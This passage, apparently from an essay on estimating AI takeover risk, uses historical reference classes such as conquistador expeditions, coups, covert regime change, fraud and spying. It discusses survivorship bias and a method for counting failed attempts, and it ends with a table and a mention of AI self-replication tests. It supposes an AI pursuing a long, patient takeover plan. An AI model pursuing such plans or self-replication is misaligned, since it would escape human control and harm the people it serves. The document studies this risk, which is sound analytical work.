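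Human limits also shaped the plans that people tried. The leader of a Spanish expedition usually set out deep in debt, and his men expected a share of the profits. When riches failed to appear, they often rebelled or went off on their own. This ruled out any plan that needed twenty years of unpaid work. Conspirators also want results within their lifetimes, and they keep their groups small because members talk. An AI might try a plan that needed thousands of patient workers. History contains few examples of such plans, but their rarity is not evidence that they would fail.

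### Choosing cases before knowing how they ended

Researchers can reduce these errors by deciding what to count before they look at who won. A practical procedure has five steps:

1. *Define an attempt without using its outcome.* For example, a researcher could include every expedition of fewer than 1,000 Europeans that set out between 1492 and 1600 to take control of territory. Governors normally authorized Spanish expeditions in advance, so their permits would be a good place to start.
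2. *Count the failures*, including those that ended early. Pizarro's first two expeditions would count separately from his third.
3. *Record luck, both good and bad.* Pizarro was lucky to arrive just after a civil war had weakened the Incas, and Narváez was unlucky that a hurricane hit his fleet on the way to Florida.
4. *Give a probability for each level of ability*, instead of one level that is "enough". Coups are a good model, since officers inside the political elite succeed more than twice as often as those outside it.
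5. *Repeat the exercise with other reference classes*, and report how much the answer changes.

The definition should also fix when to judge the outcome. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who ended a study of Chilean inflation in 1961, when the rate had fallen to 10 percent from 33 percent two years earlier. He concluded that countries eventually learn to control inflation, but Chile showed no sign of this in the next decade. Similarly, Afonso's campaign looks more successful if the account ends with the capture of Malacca in 1511 than if it continues to his failure at Aden in 1513.

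Kokotajlo followed part of this procedure when he went back to the conquistadors. While reading a 1,400-page history, he published predictions about what he would conclude from it, most of them with a level of confidence. He was 80 percent confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without the help of disease. Afterwards he put the chance above 10 percent and possibly above 50. A reader praised the exercise but pointed out that the criteria for judging the predictions were vague. The final estimate is also very wide, even though it concerns the most famous and best-documented of these conquests.

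The hardest step is usually finding the denominator, the total number of attempts. Wald could learn about the missing bombers because he knew how many had taken off. In one example from Casselman, 400 planes leave and 380 return, 60 of them damaged. If enemy fire brought down the other 20, and every hit was equally dangerous, a plane had about an 85 percent chance of surviving each hit. Someone who saw only the 60 damaged planes might think hits were harmless, since all of them had made it home.

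Researchers have a comparable total for only some of the human groups that people use as benchmarks for AI.

| Human group | Usable denominator? | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Coup plotters | Yes, 457 to 880 attempts, depending on the database | Many plots that never became open attempts |
| The CIA, for covert regime change | Yes, 64 attempts from 1947 to 1989 | Later attempts and those of other countries |
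| Terrorist groups and insurgencies | Yes, 648 groups and 89 insurgencies | Groups that collapsed before anyone noticed them |
| Small conquering forces | Not yet, but historians could build one | Expeditions that left few documents |
| Weapons programmes | Only a rough one, with few cases | Programmes that are still secret |
| State hacking units | No | Intrusions that nobody found, and most failures |
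| Fraudsters | No, only large collections of detected cases | Frauds that nobody detected |
| Spies | No | Agents who were never caught, and people who quietly refused to help |

Hacking and fraud are among the activities that current AI does best, but human attempts at them are among the most poorly recorded. Tests of AI can partly make up for this, because developers can log every run, including failures. Air and colleagues, for example, could report exactly how many of their self-replication runs failed, whereas historians cannot count every failed attempt at spying. But success rates on undefended test servers could be very different from those against real targets.
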